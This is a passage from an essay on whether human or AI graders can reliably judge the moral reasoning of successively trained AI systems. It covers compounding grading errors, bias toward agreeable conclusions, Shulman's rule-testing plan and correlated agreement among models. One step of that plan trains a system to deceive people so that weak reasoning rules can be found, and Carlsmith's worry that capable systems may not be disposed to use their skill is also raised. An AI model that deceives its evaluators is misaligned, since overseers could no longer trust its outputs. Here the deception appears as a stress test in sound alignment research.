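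This seems to conflict with the finding that people judge an argument more strictly when they think a stranger wrote it. Both can be true, because a reader looking for faults may find some that the author missed, while a reader only checking whether the text is acceptable may simply agree with it. The graders should therefore look for mistakes instead of giving each answer a general mark. Another philosopher, Dale Miller, replied to Schwitzgebel that publication in a leading ethics journal is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters whether a human wrote the paper. That would justify trusting very demanding graders, but they would need a lot of time.

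### Are AI graders better at judging than producing?

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if people can recognize philosophy somewhat better than their own, it would be a bit surprising if this ability abruptly stopped at some higher level. But it could fade gradually, and AI systems don't always have it. In a later comment on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai noted that image generators had become much better at drawing hands, but that leading models still couldn't count the fingers in a picture. Shown a picture with eight fingers, three models answered ten and another answered twelve. Today's models are more capable, but the example shows that AI can improve at producing something without improving as much at checking it.

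AI graders have some advantages. In the discussion on Daily Nous, Matthew Braham described marking 49 answers to an ethics exam question and then having Claude mark them. He judged that Claude had outperformed him, because he had missed points, grown tired and been harsher on untidy handwriting. But Claude had written model answers from his lecture notes, so it had an answer key. Someone grading a system that reasons better than any lecturer would have no such key.

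### How mistakes accumulate

Suppose that in each round the developer chooses the system that the graders rate highest, and that this has a 90% chance of being a real improvement in moral reasoning. If the rounds are independent, the chance that all five of the first five choices are correct is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

The process has about a 59% chance of completing five rounds without a mistake and about a 35% chance of completing ten. For it to have a 90% chance over five rounds, the graders would need to be right about 98% of the time in each round.

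The 90% figure is only an assumption, and the rounds may not be independent. The chance that every choice is correct could be as high as 90% if the same conditions make them all correct, or as low as 50% if mistakes never happen together.

A mistake also matters less if a later round can correct it. If each round after a bad choice has a 50% chance of getting the process back on track, the chance of being on track after five rounds is about 84%. If the chance of recovery is only 10%, the figure falls to 66%.

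In ethics, recovery from a bad initial choice may be unlikely. If the philosophers choose a system because they like its confident style, that system will probably favor the same style when it chooses its successor. In mathematics, a developer could notice the problem by testing each generation on problems with known answers. The nearest equivalent in ethics is for people to keep testing every generation on their firmest moral verdicts. Anyone can reject a system that approves of torturing a child for fun, however many rounds of grading produced it. These tests would catch a disastrous mistake, but they might miss a system that was slightly too willing to sacrifice old patients for young ones.

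### Can graders ignore whether they agree?

Bentham's Bulldog says graders should ignore whether they agree with a system unless its conclusion is absurd. This rule would be hard to follow because people tend to rate reasons for their own side more highly. Even if graders followed it, reasoning skill alone might not lead to the truth.

Suppose one system, North, is a superb utilitarian, and another, South, is a superb follower of Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never use people merely as a means. Both reason validly and have thoughtful replies to all the objections. A grader who ignores their conclusions would give them equal marks, so the developer might as well choose between them at random. If North is chosen and grades the next generation, a slight bias toward arguments like its own could make every later system a utilitarian. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian might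 be no better or worse than the ideal utilitarian. If so, moral reasoners could keep getting more skilled without ever converging on one answer.

*Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi, 2018) argues that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. On this view, if utilitarianism is correct, an expert must accept it and use it to support her advice. A grader who ignored which theory a system accepted would miss part of what makes it an expert. This view may be too strong, since someone could give reliable advice without a theory, just as people speak grammatically without knowing the rules. But a good moral reasoner must at least tend to reach the right conclusions, and no one can grade that without a view about which conclusions are right.

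Bentham's Bulldog replies that philosophy can't be purely a formal skill, because people have learned substantive things from it, such as that we shouldn't rank populations by average welfare. The example is good, but it supports using intuitions about conclusions as evidence. Philosophers rejected average welfare largely because it can count creating tormented people as an improvement, which nearly everyone finds unacceptable. A grader could rely on verdicts as widespread and firm as this one and stay neutral about the rest. This would rule out some bad theories, though it probably wouldn't settle whether North or South is right about kidneys.

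A skilled system might also fail to use its skill when it matters. Cholbi points out that a person can have a lot of moral knowledge and still not deserve trust. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction for AI. He expects advanced systems to become capable of the philosophy people would endorse on reflection, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. Grades on sample essays mostly measure what a system can do.

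### Choosing a method by its results elsewhere

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai considers whether people could learn to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning. An AI system with that understanding could tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. But working out what makes philosophical reasoning good is itself a philosophical problem, so people would need to recognize the right solution without such a system to help them. One participant in the discussion was more hopeful and thought careful people could work on the problem with help from a cooperative AI system.

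Carl Shulman, who studies how advanced AI could change society, suggested another approach in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice. It has several steps:

1. Write different sets of rules for good reasoning. One rule might tell a system to state its hypothesis before it looks at the data, and another to ask whether it would judge the evidence the same way if the political sides were reversed.
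2. See which set gives the best results on questions with known answers.
3. Keep the rules few and simple, so that nobody can hide the answers in them.
4. Train a system to deceive people while following the rules, and improve the rules until it fails.
5. Have AI systems apply the same rules to harder questions, including philosophical ones.

Shulman draws his evidence that simple rules can help from science. He estimates that only about half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate, meaning that other researchers who repeat them get the same result. Some journals now decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows its results, and he says those studies replicate about as well as they should. The rule works without anyone knowing in advance which results are true.

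Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan, but notes that good reasoning about checkable questions may differ from good reasoning about ethics, where success may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Suppose that, on moral questions only, North gives little weight to intuitions about particular cases and South gives them a lot. They could make identical forecasts and solve the same mathematical problems, but they would still disagree about the former donor, and their test results would not show which of them was right.

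How much the lack of an answer key matters depends partly on what philosophy is like. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, describes Williamson's view that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural science. If he is right, methods that succeed in other fields have a better chance of succeeding in philosophy. But moral philosophers usually have to argue about the premises, whereas mathematicians can settle a dispute with a proof.

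Readers on Forethought's site suggested ways to fill the gap. One was to also ask whether a system's rules of reasoning seem plausible in themselves, and another was to test systems on philosophical questions where we are already confident of the answer. Both seem sensible, but they rely on the judgments that Shulman's plan was meant to avoid.

Shulman also suggests tests that are closer to philosophy because the evidence doesn't settle the answer. For example, developers could test whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1900 could predict quantum mechanics. He admits that history provides few independent tests of this kind, because a system trained on the answer about quantum mechanics has a large hint about whether people will invent nuclear weapons.

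The plan should help most with the factual claims inside moral arguments. Shulman's example is the old argument that a profession should exclude women because women don't want to join it. If women didn't want to join, nobody would need to exclude them. Many bad moral views have relied on false claims about what would happen if people had more freedom, and a system with a strong record on factual questions could expose such claims. In the kidney argument, it could check whether the years rule would really save as many years as North says.

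### When independent systems agree

If several AI systems that think differently reach the same moral conclusion, they may have found the truth. Bentham's Bulldog would trust them where they agree. Shulman makes a similar point about science in the 80,000 Hours interview. Religions have many incompatible creation stories, but scientists of every religion agree about when the dinosaurs lived, and even someone who knows no geology can see that this agreement is impressive.

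Agreement is much weaker evidence if one party is copying another. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If we already know what the guru thinks, learning that 1,000 followers agree with him adds no evidence. A second opinion adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false.

Suppose the evaluator thinks the years rule is equally likely to be fair or unfair, and that North would endorse it 80% of the time if it were fair and 40% of the time if it were not. North's endorsement then raises her confidence that the rule is fair from 50% to 67%. The effect of a second endorsement, from South, depends on how it is related to North's.

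| How South is related to North | Her confidence after both endorse the rule |
|---|---|
| Equally reliable and independent | 80% |
| Agrees with North 95% of the time if the rule is fair, 90% if it is unfair | 68% |
| Always copies North | 67% |

A doctor could estimate rates like these from past diagnoses, but the evaluator has to guess them. The middle row may best describe current AI systems, because different companies train their models on many of the same books and websites, and then on the approval of people with similar tastes. If a debunking argument is right about human intuitions, models that learned from human writing could all share the same mistake.

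Philosophers show little sign of converging. A writer on Leiter Reports (2026) argues that every significant question in philosophy has produced credible disagreement for millennia, and that supposedly refuted theories keep returning. If AI systems suddenly agreed on one of these questions, they might have found an argument that everyone else had missed, or their developers might have trained them in the same way. An evaluator could learn something by asking whether people who start with different views also find the argument convincing.

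How much agreement among AI systems tells us also depends on what makes a moral judgment correct. If moral facts are independent of us, agreement between very different kinds of mind would be good evidence about them. If the standard is what people would endorse on reflection, agreement matters less than whether the systems understand people, because they could all agree on a way of valuing lives that no human would accept after any amount of thought.

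A developer could make agreement between systems more informative by starting them from different moral assumptions and different collections of texts. Goldman notes that a second expert can add evidence even after hearing the first expert's reasons, if she considers objections he never thought of and could have ended up disagreeing. So if South first rejected the years rule, raised an objection that North overlooked, and accepted the rule only after finding an answer to that objection, its agreement should count for more than that of ten systems that favoured the rule from the start.
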